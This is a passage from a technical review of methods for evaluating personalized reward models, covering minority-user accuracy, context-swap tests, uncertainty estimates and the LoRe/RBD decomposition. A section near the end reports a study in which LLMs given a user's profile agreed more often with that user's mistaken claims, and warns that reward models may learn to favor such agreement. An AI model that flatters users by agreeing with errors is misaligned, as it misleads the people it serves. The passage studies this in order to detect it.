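*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used larger simulated populations to test whether models generally do worse for people with unusual preferences, which one dissenting user can't show. It gave each user a support rate, which is how often the other users would make the same choices. Its version of PersonalLLM has 100 users, each with 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs. Each pair contrasts the user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

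The second dataset, DSP, has 500 users who each prefer one of five response styles. Academic is preferred by 60% of users and business by 25%. Entertainment, literature and plain are each preferred by 5%, and these three groups are the minority. Each pair contrasts a response in the user's preferred style with one in a random other style. A user's support rate is the share of users who prefer the same style.

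All the models use Qwen3-4B. Dong and colleagues call P-RLHF "Personalized RM". The reweighted version gives minority users' data more weight in training. PAFO, the researchers' own method, trains a specialist model for each preference group, then a single model to reproduce the specialists' score differences. That single model doesn't need the user's group as input at test time.

| Method | PersonalLLM overall | Minority | Majority | DSP overall | Minority | Majority |
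|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, user-blind | 83.2% | 56.7% | 87.9% | 71.7% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 81.3% | 50.3% | 86.7% | 70.2% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 80.6% | 34.0% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 86.5% | 70.3% | 89.3% | 77.1% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, reweighted | 87.6% | 73.3% | 90.1% | 75.8% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
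| PAFO | 88.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 78.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Every method predicts the majority more accurately than the minority. Zhao and colleagues fit a straight line to per-user accuracy against support rate. On PersonalLLM, the slope is 0.77 for the user-blind model, so accuracy is about 7.7 points higher for a user with 10 points more support. If a model copied a random other user's choice, its accuracy would equal the support rate and the slope would be 1. PAFO lowers the slope to 0.42, which is still well above zero.

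Group Preference Optimization does worst for the PersonalLLM minority, although it did best for user 8 in Dong and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different base models, users and amounts of data, so a method's results for minority users in one setup may not carry over to another.

The DSP results show why pooled accuracy isn't enough. A user-blind model could recognize the five styles and rank them by popularity. It would be right 100% of the time for users who prefer the academic style, 75% for those who prefer the business style, and 25% on average for those who prefer the other three. Its overall accuracy would be 82.5%, higher than any method in the table. If PAFO and P-RLHF were compared only with this majority baseline, they would seem to have learned nothing about individuals.

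The subgroup scores show that PAFO and P-RLHF have learned individual preferences. A user-blind model can raise its minority accuracy only by ranking minority styles above popular ones, which lowers its majority accuracy. If it predicts 78.7% of majority choices, as PAFO does, it can predict at most about 41% of minority choices. PAFO predicts 74.5% of them, and P-RLHF nearly as many. The other two personalized methods predict 31% and 34%, close to the user-blind model's 31.5%, so their results give no evidence of personalization.

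These users never contradict themselves, but real people sometimes do. With real people, accuracy could rise with support even if a model had learned everyone's preferences perfectly, because someone who answers carelessly will agree less often with others and be harder to predict. An evaluator would need people to repeat some of their choices to separate carelessness from unusual taste.

### Averaging over groups of similar users

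*P-GenRM* tests on real people and reports results averaged over groups. Its model takes three of a user's past choices, generates a persona and a weighted list of criteria for the current question, and scores both responses against them. The 8-billion-parameter version had a pooled accuracy of 65.32% on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, compared with 63.27% for the user-blind Bradley-Terry model of the same size.

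To check whether common preferences dominated the result, the researchers sorted the PRISM examples into 50 groups by the similarity of the preference descriptions the model wrote. The groups contain between 18 and 930 examples, with a median of 105. Accuracy ranges from 58.1% to 75.1% across groups and averages 65.21%, almost the same as the pooled figure. The researchers conclude that the model does not overfit to majority personas.

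The closeness of the two averages is weak evidence for this. The groups are based on similar descriptions, not similar votes, so people in a small group may well choose what most other people would. PRISM has only one judge per pair, so this can't be checked directly. The spread of accuracies across groups isn't very informative either. Its standard deviation is 4.0 points, about what random variation alone would produce in groups of this size even if the model were equally accurate for all of them.

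A user-blind Bradley-Terry model with 70 billion parameters has a pooled score of 63.44% and an average score of 60.64% over the same groups. P-GenRM leads it by 1.9 points on the pooled score and by 4.6 points on the group average, so P-GenRM seems to do relatively better on the smaller groups. But P-GenRM's own descriptions define the groups, and this might favor it.

In another test, the model scored responses using only the preferences of eight similar users, leaving out the user's own. Accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM and from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena. This is better evidence that the model uses something specific to the individual.

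### How uncertain the scores are

The published margins for P-GenRM are standard errors over five runs. They measure how much the result varies when the same test is repeated, but not how much it would vary with different users. To estimate that, the evaluator should use a bootstrap that draws users at random with replacement, keeps all of each user's choices together, and recomputes the score, repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores is the 95% confidence interval.

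Resampling individual choices instead of users gives confidence intervals that are too narrow, because a model that is wrong about someone's taste will get many of that person's choices wrong. In PAFO's PersonalLLM results, the 95% margin on overall accuracy would be about ±1.4 points if the 2,000 test choices were independent. The published spread of per-user accuracy implies a margin of about ±2.3 points when users are the sampling unit.

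*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used this kind of bootstrap, with 4,000 resamples of 1,394 PRISM users. The method adjusts a reward model's scores to each person's use of the rating scale, since some people give higher ratings or use a wider range. It reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6% (interval 7.6% to 9.4%). Rescaling a user's scores doesn't normally change which response scores higher, so pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34%, and none of the accuracy measures above would detect the improvement.

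When several users judge the same pairs, their choices on each pair are also correlated, because a confusing pair affects everyone, so the evaluator should resample both users and pairs. With only five users, as in TL;DR, the evaluator can't learn much about other people by resampling, and it's better to limit the conclusion to those five.

Two models should be compared on the same choices. Subtracting one model's score from the other's within each resample removes the variation that comes from some choices being harder for both. In the 1,000-pair example, the personalized model leads the majority baseline by 0.6 points overall, with a margin of about ±1.0 even if the choices are independent. On contested pairs it leads by 6.7 points, with a margin of about ±3.0. The overall lead is smaller than its margin, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure could easily miss the improvement that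 is clear on contested pairs.

Accuracy differences in small subgroups should be interpreted with particular caution. On PersonalLLM, PAFO's minority accuracy is 1.7 points higher than reweighted P-RLHF's, but the minority has only 15 users and 300 test choices, so the lead amounts to five choices. The lead on DSP is also 1.7 points, which amounts to 26 of the minority's 1,500 choices.

### Why not to rank individual users

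Scores for individuals are much less certain. A PRISM user with the median 22 pairs in PersonalRewardBench contributes about seven to the test. If the model predicts five of the seven correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy on that user runs from 29% to 96%. If the true accuracy were 65% for all 378 PRISM test users, and each had seven pairs, a ranking of users by score would reflect only chance. About 75 of them would score below 50%, and almost 20 would score 100%.

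Eldagla and colleagues had more data per user, with a median of 15 held-out pairs in PRISM and a range of 8 to 32. The standard error of a typical user's accuracy is still about 12 percentage points. Measuring one person's accuracy to within five points would take about 350 pairs.

If individual estimates are necessary, the evaluator can pull each one toward the average of all users. Raj does this for rating scales, giving a user's own estimate the weight

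ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values across users and V is the sampling variance of that user's estimate. The same formula works for accuracy. If true accuracies average 65% with a standard deviation of 5 points, seven pairs get a weight of only 0.07. A user with seven correct predictions out of seven then has an estimated accuracy of 67.5%, not 100%.

Measures of inequality between users have the same weakness, because random variation makes users look more different than they are. Chance alone would produce about a third of the variance in PAFO's per-user accuracy on PersonalLLM, where each user has 20 test pairs. Averages over predefined groups, such as users with low support rates, are more reliable if the groups are large enough.

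### Noise and damage on consensus pairs

Disagreement weighting gives the most weight to evenly split pairs, including those on which people choose almost at random. Fitting this noise in the training data doesn't raise a model's expected score on new choices, because no model can predict random choices it hasn't seen. But the noise does make real personalization harder to detect, because it lowers the consistency ceiling.

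Noise or habit can raise a score in two cases. The first is when the same votes determine both the weights and the correct answers. Splitting the voters into two groups prevents this. The second is when users have habits unrelated to the content, such as picking whichever response comes first. A model given the display order could predict these choices and score higher for it. Showing users the responses in random order, and withholding that order from the model, solves this.

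The objection is stronger for consensus pairs. Disagreement-weighted accuracy gives a unanimous pair zero weight, and discordant-user accuracy leaves it out. If the personalized model in the example predicted only 60% of choices on consensus pairs, its pooled accuracy would fall to 66%, but it would still score 80% on both measures.

Dong and colleagues found this kind of damage when they retested their models on RewardBench, a general benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. The reward model scored 0.92 on safety and 0.84 on reasoning before training on P-SOUPS. Afterward, the individual models scored 0.82 and 0.77, a loss that the researchers call a "personalization tax". But the global model, which has no information about users, scored even lower, with 0.70 and 0.58. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on this dataset and not from personalization, which an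 evaluator could miss by testing only the personalized models.

In PAFO's experiments, further training P-RLHF on minority users' data alone raised minority accuracy on DSP from 69.7% to 82.7% but lowered majority accuracy from 78.4% to 49.4%. The further-trained model would still score better than the original on a measure that counted only minority users.

The best answer to the objection is to report accuracy on contested and consensus pairs side by side, each with its majority baseline and number of choices, so that readers can judge the trade-off themselves. In the 1,000-pair example, 70% of the choices are on consensus pairs, so each point lost there cancels a gain of 2.3 points on contested pairs. The personalized model lost 2 points on consensus pairs and gained 6.7 on contested pairs, which puts it slightly ahead overall. The 70 additional errors on consensus pairs may be tolerable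 if the responses differ only in polish, but not if one response in a pair gives dangerous advice, so the evaluator should read the consensus pairs that the model gets wrong.

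## Testing whether the prediction depends on the user

A more direct test is to change the user information given to the model and see whether its predictions change. This test needs only one judge per pair, so it also works on PRISM and Chatbot Arena. But the predictions can change a lot without becoming more accurate for any user, so the evaluator has to measure the change in predictions and the change in accuracy separately.

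### Changing only the context

The evaluator scores each test pair four times with the same prompt, two responses and trained model, changing only the context. The context is the user's own, empty, a random other user's, or that of a similar user, such as someone who asks about the same topics. No context may include a verdict on the test pair. The correct answer is always the original user's choice.

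Write c for the context and y⁺ for the response the user chose. The score margin is

m(c) = r(x, y⁺, c) − r(x, y⁻, c),

and the prediction is correct if the margin is above zero. The evaluator can then compute four quantities:

- Flip rate: the share of pairs on which the predicted winner changes when the context changes.
- Change in score margin: the average of m(own) − m(other). A positive value means that the user's own context moves the model toward the user's choices.
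- Own-none gap: accuracy with the user's own context minus accuracy with no context.
- Own-other gap: accuracy with the user's own context minus accuracy with another user's.

The score margin can show an effect that is too small to change which response wins. LLM judges need an extra check because their answers can vary from run to run. If a judge changes its answer on 12% of pairs when given the same context twice, a 12% flip rate between two users is not evidence that its answers depend on the user.

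A high flip rate doesn't imply a gain in accuracy. Every flip makes a wrong prediction right or a right one wrong, so

change in accuracy = share of pairs flipped to correct − share flipped to wrong.

Suppose adding the user's own context flips 30% of all predictions, with 20% changing from wrong to correct and 10% from correct to wrong. Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. If 15% changed in each direction, the flip rate would still be 30%, but accuracy would stay the same.

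LLMs can change their answers often even when no real user is involved. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), LLMs first picked the better of two responses, then saw two invented personas, one written to justify preferring each response. They switched their choice 36% of the time if they had first picked the response labeled as preferred in the data, and 49% of the time if they had picked the other.

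The own-other gap can be misleading too. Suppose a model scores 64% with the user's own context, 64% with none and 55% with another user's. The own-other gap is 9 points, but the user's own context doesn't improve accuracy. The gap arises because the other user's context lowers accuracy, and random disturbance alone could explain that. If that context flips 32% of predictions at random, 64% of the flips spoil a correct prediction and 36% fix a wrong one, so accuracy falls by about 9 points.

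The own-none gap measures the benefit. It can be negative, as it was when Ma and colleagues gave standard reward models raw profiles. The evaluator should report both gaps.

### A wrong-user test on news articles

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev et al., 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind, though on news categorization rather than reward modeling. A language model assigns an article to one of 15 categories, using six other articles from the same user's history as context. The researchers kept the language model (Qwen2.5-3B) fixed and trained an added network that compresses the six articles into eight vectors. They tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users and averaged the results over three training runs.

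| History the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, hidden only at test | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The own-other gap with a random user is 10.1 points, but this overstates the benefit of the user's own history, which adds only 2.3 points over a model that never had a history. Most of the gap arises because a random user's history makes the model almost 8 points worse than that baseline. A similar user's history also makes it worse than the baseline.

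The own-none gap should use a model trained without histories as the "none" baseline. Hiding the history only at test makes its benefit look like 4.8 points, about twice its real size. Giving a history to a model trained without one doesn't work either. When Romanova and colleagues tried this, the model ran category names together and gave no valid answers.

Invalid answers can distort the comparison even when they are less common. If an unusual context makes an LLM answer in the wrong format, the evaluator may count that error as a failure to personalize. Here at least 99.6% of answers were valid in each of the five conditions, so formatting can't explain the gaps.

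*P-GenRM*'s PRISM results show a similar pattern for a reward model. Its accuracy fell when it received similar users' preferences, and the drop was more than three times its lead over a user-blind model of the same size. The lead is closer than the drop to what the model gains from knowing the user.

### The topic confound

Replacing a user's history with a random user's changes the topics as well as the owner. Suppose Ana's history is mostly about politics and Ben's is mostly about sports. If the model has to categorize an article about a parliamentary budget, Ben's history may make its prediction worse because the topics don't match. Swapping the histories can't separate this effect from any effect of Ana's individual habits.

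Romanova and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the model only the category names of the six articles. Accuracy was 76.7% with the user's own categories and 68.0% with a random user's. That 8.7-point difference is 86% of the original gap, so the user's topics alone are enough to reproduce most of it.

They then made the replacement histories progressively more similar to the user's own. They first replaced each user's history with a similar one from another real user. Next, they combined articles from several other users into a synthetic history whose average embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's content) was close to that of the user's own six articles. In the final version, they also matched the category of each article. In the table, a similarity of 1 would mean the two average embeddings point in the same direction.

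| Replacement history | Similarity to the user's own | Own-other gap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random user | 0.83 | 10.1 (8.0 to 12.3) |
| Similar user | 0.90 | 3.6 (2.1 to 5.2) |
| Synthetic | 0.95 | 1.2 (0.4 to 1.9) |
| Synthetic, same categories | 0.94 | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.8) |

The gap shrinks from 10.1 points to about 1 as the content becomes more similar. An alternative interval for the last row, based only on variation among the three training runs, is −0.3 to 2.1, so even the remaining gap is uncertain.

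The results for individual topics support the same explanation. When the new article's category appeared among the user's six articles, showing the model that history raised accuracy by 9.7 points compared with hiding it. When the category didn't appear there, showing the history lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. When the category appeared only in the similar user's history, accuracy was 4.6 points higher with that history than with the user's own. The model wasn't just choosing the most common category in the history, because that rule is right only 43.6% of the time.

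The synthetic histories don't completely isolate the effect of identity. Each one combines data from almost six people on average, so it may be less coherent than a real history. Those people may also share the user's preferences, which would make the own-other gap too small. Even a model that personalizes perfectly could show no gap if the other user had the same tastes.

*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a finer version of this control. It replaces single records in a user's history with records of similar content from other users, and rejects a record if fewer than three matches are close enough. The researchers also check whether the matching procedure could itself create an apparent effect, but they say the comparison still doesn't identify a causal effect of user identity.

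### Known users and new users

All 323 users in the news experiment also had articles in the training file. To test performance on new users, Romanova and colleagues split the users into two halves, trained models on one half at a time, and evaluated each model on both halves. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the user's own history added compared with each alternative, with 95% intervals.

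| Alternative | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| History hidden at test | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Random user | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Synthetic | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Synthetic, same categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For unseen users, the random swap produces a gap of almost 8 points, but there is no clear evidence that their own history helps. An evaluator who ran only the random swap would probably conclude, wrongly, that it does. The true benefit for unseen users may be smaller than 0.8 points, because hiding history at test exaggerated the benefit in the main experiment. The researchers didn't train models without history on the two halves, so this is uncertain. The intervals are also consistent with a modest benefit.

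One reason for the difference may be that a history can work as a user ID. The researchers trained models with each user's history replaced by that of one similar user, always the same one. These models were 78.9% accurate, close to the 79.4% of models trained on the correct histories. When they received the users' own histories at test, their accuracy fell to 76.1%. The experiment can't show whether the models learned to recognize each borrowed history and associate it with the right user's articles, or learned from the content of the borrowed articles.

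The same could happen in a reward model. If Ana's past choices always appear together in training, the model can use them to recognize her and recall what she tends to choose, without learning how to infer preferences from choices. Testing on new users prevents the model from relying on this recall.

Small experiments on other tasks also found little benefit from using the user's own history. In a movie-tagging test on unseen users, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's and 49.6% with a random user's. It fell to 45.1% with the history hidden, so having some history helped, but it didn't seem to matter whose it was. This test had only one training run. On four further tasks, which included predicting product ratings and writing headlines, swapping the history made no difference beyond the variation between runs.

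### Swapping users who disagree about a pair

Reward models allow a better control than news categorization does. In a user's past choices, the prompts and responses show the topic, and the record of which response the user chose shows the preference. If Ana and Ben judged many of the same pairs, the evaluator can build both users' contexts from only those pairs. The contexts then contain the same prompts and responses and differ only in the recorded choices on which Ana and Ben disagreed, which removes the topic confound.

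Suppose Ana and Carla chose the short response in a contested pair and Ben chose the long one. The evaluator scores the pair with each user's context in turn. A model that has learned their preferences should score the short response higher for Ana and Carla and the long one higher for Ben.

Accuracy isn't the best way to summarize this test. Ana and Ben chose opposite responses, so a prediction made with Ben's context is right for Ana exactly when it is wrong for Ben. Averaged over all such pairs of users, the own-other gap in accuracy is therefore 2D − 1, where D is discordant-user accuracy, so the gap adds no information beyond D. Ana and Carla chose the same response. If they exchange contexts, they also exchange predictions, so the average gap over pairs like theirs is always zero.

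Comparing flip rates is more useful:

| Model | Flip rate, users who chose opposite responses | Flip rate, users who chose the same response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 0% | 0% |
| Reacts to each user's context at random | 50% | 50% |
| Predicts 80% of choices, with independent errors | 68% | 32% |
| Predicts every choice | 100% | 0% |

In the third row, two users who disagree get opposite predictions if the model is right about both (64%) or wrong about both (4%). Two users who agree get opposite predictions if it is right about only one of them (32%). A model that reacts to irrelevant details in the context would give opposite predictions about equally often in both columns, so a higher rate for users who disagree is evidence that the model responds to preferences.

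No published reward-model study appears to have run this test with real users. Eldagla and colleagues run a fairly similar test, scoring each user's held-out pairs with a reward function fitted to another user, but they choose that other user at random. Two other studies create an artificial opponent by reversing a user's past choices.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* applies the reversal to reward models that read past choices in the prompt. On average, only 14.05% of initially correct predictions changed. (This figure excludes pairs the model initially got wrong, which the flip rate defined above includes.) The models did use the past choices, which on one dataset with simulated users raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 48% to 97% and a Llama model's from 50% to almost 100%.

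The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognizing which questions a user had asked, instead of connecting the labels "chosen" and "rejected" with the right responses. Those accuracies come from the training data, so the models may also have memorized some answers. The gain of almost 50 points from adding context therefore doesn't show that the models interpreted the choices in it correctly. Rewording the prompt didn't help.

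Their proposed method instead uses each past choice to adjust some of the model's weights. The adjustment is proportional to the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, so swapping which response was chosen reverses the adjustment.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests whether the vector that Variational Preference Learning (VPL) infers from a user's past choices changes when every choice is reversed. On the simple Pets dataset, a version of VPL built on Llama-3.2-3B learned to reverse the sign of the vector's average values. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B ended up producing almost the same vector for the original and reversed choices, so it had stopped encoding the user's preferences.

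This failure is called posterior collapse. Kim and Kim suggest that it happens because preferences expressed in complex text are hard to compress into a vector, and because the model can predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone. Posterior collapse could explain why VPL's accuracy matched the global model's for every user in Dong and colleagues' PersonalLLM experiment.

Inspecting the vector is an easy way to detect such a model, but a changed vector doesn't prove that the predictions improve. Kim and Kim's own method trains the model to produce opposite vectors for opposite choices, so it should pass this check. Reversing every choice also creates an unrealistic user who prefers wrong answers to accurate ones. Ben's choices are a better test because he disagrees with Ana about length but presumably agrees with her about accuracy.

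### Ruling out chance

If context helps only a few users, the average gap may be small. An evaluator might instead count the users who seem to benefit, but chance alone can make that count large. Suppose each user has 20 test pairs, and adding their context flips a random 20% of predictions, with each flip equally likely to help or hurt. About 22% of users would appear to gain at least 10 percentage points in accuracy.

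Romanova and colleagues found a similar problem in their news experiment. For each user, they calculated the gap between results using that user's own history and results using a random user's. The 10% of users with the largest gaps accounted for 51% of the total. But there were only about five test articles per user, so most of the individual gaps were noise, and the 51% figure is weak evidence that a small minority was responsible for much of the effect.

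To check whether this concentration was real, they simulated a population in which the history had the same average effect on everyone. They pooled the results for all articles, randomly drew as many for each user as that user actually had, and repeated the draw 2,000 times. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every user's gap is the same size and approaches 1 if a single user accounts for the entire gap. The coefficient was 0.761 in the real data and averaged 0.758 in the simulations, so the apparent concentration is about what chance would produce.

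A second simulation removed the effect by randomly swapping the two results for each article. It gave a Gini coefficient of 0.791, higher than the real data's, so even a useless history would seem to benefit a small minority.

There was weak evidence that the effect differs between users. The standard deviation of the gaps was 0.323, compared with 0.294 in simulations where every user had the same effect. The observed value exceeded the simulated one in all six runs across two model sizes, but only three of those differences were individually significant, before correction for multiple tests. The data can't show which users benefit.

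An earlier paper, *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), presents a method for answering the same question about a health app. It studies HeartSteps, a trial in which an app decided up to five times a day whether to send a suggestion to be active. The app used reinforcement learning to estimate how much a suggestion would increase each person's step count. For 18 of the 63 people with enough data, the estimate was almost always positive or almost always negative, so the app appeared to have learned what worked for them.

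The app's decisions were partly random, so such patterns could arise by chance. The researchers simulated the trial 500 times with the same algorithm, but with step counts that suggestions couldn't affect. About 20% of the simulated trials had at least as many people with consistent estimates as the real trial. The total of 18 is therefore not strong evidence that the app learned anything.

The direction of the estimates is more informative. In the real trial, 17 of the 18 people had consistently positive estimates, more than in any of the simulated trials. The researchers also compared each person with 500 simulations of that person, and for 13 of the 18, the real pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance.

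These results still don't show that people needed different treatment. The simulation assumed that suggestions help nobody. If they help everyone, the estimates would also be consistently positive, and an app that sent suggestions to everyone would do just as well. For a reward model, the simulation should therefore assume that all users share the same preferences, not that they have none. An evaluator could run it as follows:

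1. Train a user-blind model and use its predicted probabilities to simulate each user's choices on the pairs that they judged.
2. Train the personalized model on the simulated choices and measure the own-other gap, or the number of users who gain at least 10 points.
3. Repeat with new simulated choices, and count how often the result is at least as large as on the real data.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but 20 repetitions are enough for a basic test, because if the users shared the same preferences, the real result would exceed all 20 simulated ones only about 5% of the time.

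### Stereotypes and sycophancy

A model can also respond to the user systematically in ways that have little to do with that person's preferences. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gave reward models descriptions of users and measured how their scores changed. For users described as anxious, distressed and low in confidence, one model (ArmoRM) raised its scores by 0.76 standard deviations and another (Skywork) lowered its scores by 1.12. The researchers conclude that the models react to these labels in arbitrary ways that depend on their training.

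The opposite directions are good evidence for this, since the two models can't both be right about the same people. But the size of the shifts doesn't show how often the predicted winner would change, because a description may raise both responses' scores equally.

To test for stereotyping, an evaluator can take the other context from someone with the same age, country and other listed characteristics who chose the opposite response. A model that relies only on those characteristics will make the same prediction for both people. With simulated users, the evaluator can instead assign preferences at random, independently of the characteristics. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personalized writing style, uses a related safeguard. It is equally likely to reward a response for following a style principle as for going against it, so a system that doesn't use information about the user scores 5.5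 out of 10 on average. *APM* reports that without this safeguard, an LLM judge gave higher scores to responses that merely looked personalized.

Sycophancy is harder to detect because it can depend on the model having the right user's information. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or doubt. They gave 14 LLMs 3,298 messages from simulated users, each designed to invite agreement. Adding the matching user's profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while adding another user's profile made little difference.

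The increase occurred in all 14 models and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These LLMs clearly used information about the particular user, but doing so made their answers worse. The experiment tested LLMs that write responses, so it doesn't show how often reward models make the same mistake.

Accuracy may not reveal that a reward model has learned to favor agreement with the user, because people sometimes choose the response that agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred response in Chatbot Arena was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 percentage points. A reward model that learned to favor agreement in such cases would predict those votes more accurately. In Community Alignment, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points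 overall and slightly negative for mistaken moral claims, so the risk depends on the dataset.

An evaluator can test for sycophancy with pairs in which one response corrects a user's mistaken claim and the other agrees with it. If the user's own context makes the model switch to the agreeing response more often than another user's context does, sycophancy may explain part of the own-other gap on ordinary pairs.

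## Separating shared improvement from individual preference

Some personalized models allow a more direct test than swapping contexts, because a user affects the score only through a short list of numbers. An evaluator can delete those numbers and see how far accuracy falls. Eldagla and colleagues designed a model for this test. It predicted choices better than an off-the-shelf reward model on two datasets of real people, but they found no reliable benefit from its personal part.

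### How LoRe represents users

Their model extends LoRe (low-rank reward modeling), which borrows an idea from recommender systems. A table of film ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each film, is mostly empty because nobody has seen every film. If a few underlying tastes explain most ratings, each row is roughly a weighted mix of a few shared rows, and the system can fill the gaps from a handful of ratings per user. A reward model can't have a column for every possible response, so LoRe computes the scores in the shared rows from the text.

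A frozen reward model, whose own parameters no longer change, turns the prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers. LoRe learns K directions in that space, which form the columns of a matrix V, and K weights wᵤ for each user. The score is

r(x, y, u) = e(x, y)ᵀ V wᵤ.

Each direction gives the response a score, and the weights set how much each score counts for that user. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Training fits the directions and weights jointly to the known users' choices. For a new user, LoRe keeps the directions fixed and learns only the weights.

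Suppose one direction rewards accuracy and brevity, and a second rewards accuracy and length. If the model gives Ana all her weight on the first and Ben all his on the second, it ranks an accurate explanation above a wrong one for both of them, but ranks a short explanation above a long one for Ana and the reverse for Ben.

Both directions also reward accurate responses, which everyone wants. LoRe can therefore predict choices better by learning better directions, even if all users end up with the same weights. With only one direction, every user's weight is 1 and the model is user-blind. With several directions, the weights combine what users share with how they differ, so an evaluator can't tell from LoRe's prediction accuracy how much of it comes from learning individual preferences.

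### Splitting the weights into shared and personal parts

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, writes each user's weights as

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ.

The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and the deviation δᵤ belongs to user u. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a user-blind model that scores responses along the population direction, V w̄. The resulting change in accuracy measures what personalization adds:

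personal contribution = (accuracy with w̄ + δᵤ) − (accuracy with w̄ alone).

RBD allows negative weights, so one user can reward what another penalizes. Suppose one direction measures accuracy and the other brevity, with population weights of 1 and 0. Ana's deviation adds 0.5 to the brevity weight and Ben's subtracts 0.5. Each of them chooses once between an accurate and a wrong explanation, and once between a short and a long explanation that are equally accurate. With the deviations, the model predicts all four choices correctly. Without them, it still scores the accurate explanation higher than the wrong one, but it gives the short and long explanations the same score. If a tie counts as half correct, the model then predicts 75% of the choices correctly, so the personal contribution is 25 percentage points.

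The equation alone doesn't determine the split. Adding some amount to w̄ and subtracting it from every deviation leaves all predictions unchanged. Two penalties in the training loss settle the matter:

λ_pop · ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ · (1/N) · Σ ‖V δᵤ‖²,

where N is the number of users. At the minimum of the loss, the average of the personal directions V δᵤ equals λ_pop/λ_δ times the population direction. The tuned values were 0.01 and 10, so that average should be about a thousandth of the population direction. Almost everything users have in common goes into w̄, and deleting the deviations removes only their differences.

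Hiding user information after training can exaggerate the information's benefit, as it did in the news experiment by Romanova and colleagues. The risk is smaller here because w̄ is close to the average user's weights, so it isn't an unfamiliar input to the model. Exaggeration also couldn't make a real benefit look like zero.

### Deleting the personal terms on real data

Eldagla and colleagues kept the English data from Community Alignment, required at least 50 usable pairs per user, and sampled 200 users with a median of 225 pairs each. They set aside 20% of the conversation turns for tuning and 20% for testing. The frozen model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 64.0% on the test pairs without further training, and RBD scored about 3 points higher.

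Setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across training runs and numbers of directions. The whole 3-point gain therefore came from the population direction, which means the model had adapted to the dataset, as a global reward model does.

The standard deviation doesn't show how much the result would vary with other users or pairs. If deleting the deviations changed 5% of the predictions on the 9,010 test pairs, the 95% margin on the difference would be about ±0.5 points, even if the choices were independent. A personal contribution of a few tenths of a point is still possible, but one of several points is not.

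The tuned penalty λ_δ was the largest value in the initial search, so it could have suppressed real deviations. To check, the researchers tried nine values from 0 to 16, and the personal contribution stayed within noise at all of them. The run at zero is harder to interpret because, without the penalty, the loss no longer pushes shared preferences into w̄. The researchers also restricted the analysis to users with plenty of data (141 with at least 200 pairs, and 37 with at least 250) and again found no gain.

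To test on new users, they trained on 140 people, then kept V and w̄ fixed and fitted a deviation for each of the other 60, using between 5 and 50 of that person's choices. The table shows averages over three runs, with standard deviations in the last column.

| Choices per new user | Base reward model | Population direction | With fitted deviation | Change from adapting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
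| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, probably because the deviation fitted noise. With only three runs, the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain at any number of choices. The population direction was 2.9 points more accurate than the base model for people who were not in the training data, almost the same as its improvement for people who were.

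The own-other gap, measured with a direction fitted to a random other user, was about zero on both Community Alignment and PRISM. The PRISM test covered 1,029 users and 15,754 held-out pairs. The Community Alignment result adds little to the deletion test, because the fitted user directions there were all close to the population direction, so swapping them could hardly change a prediction.

A more informative test swaps directions between groups. The researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, and the second half's own direction predicted 67.2%, so what the model learned from one group worked about as well for the other.

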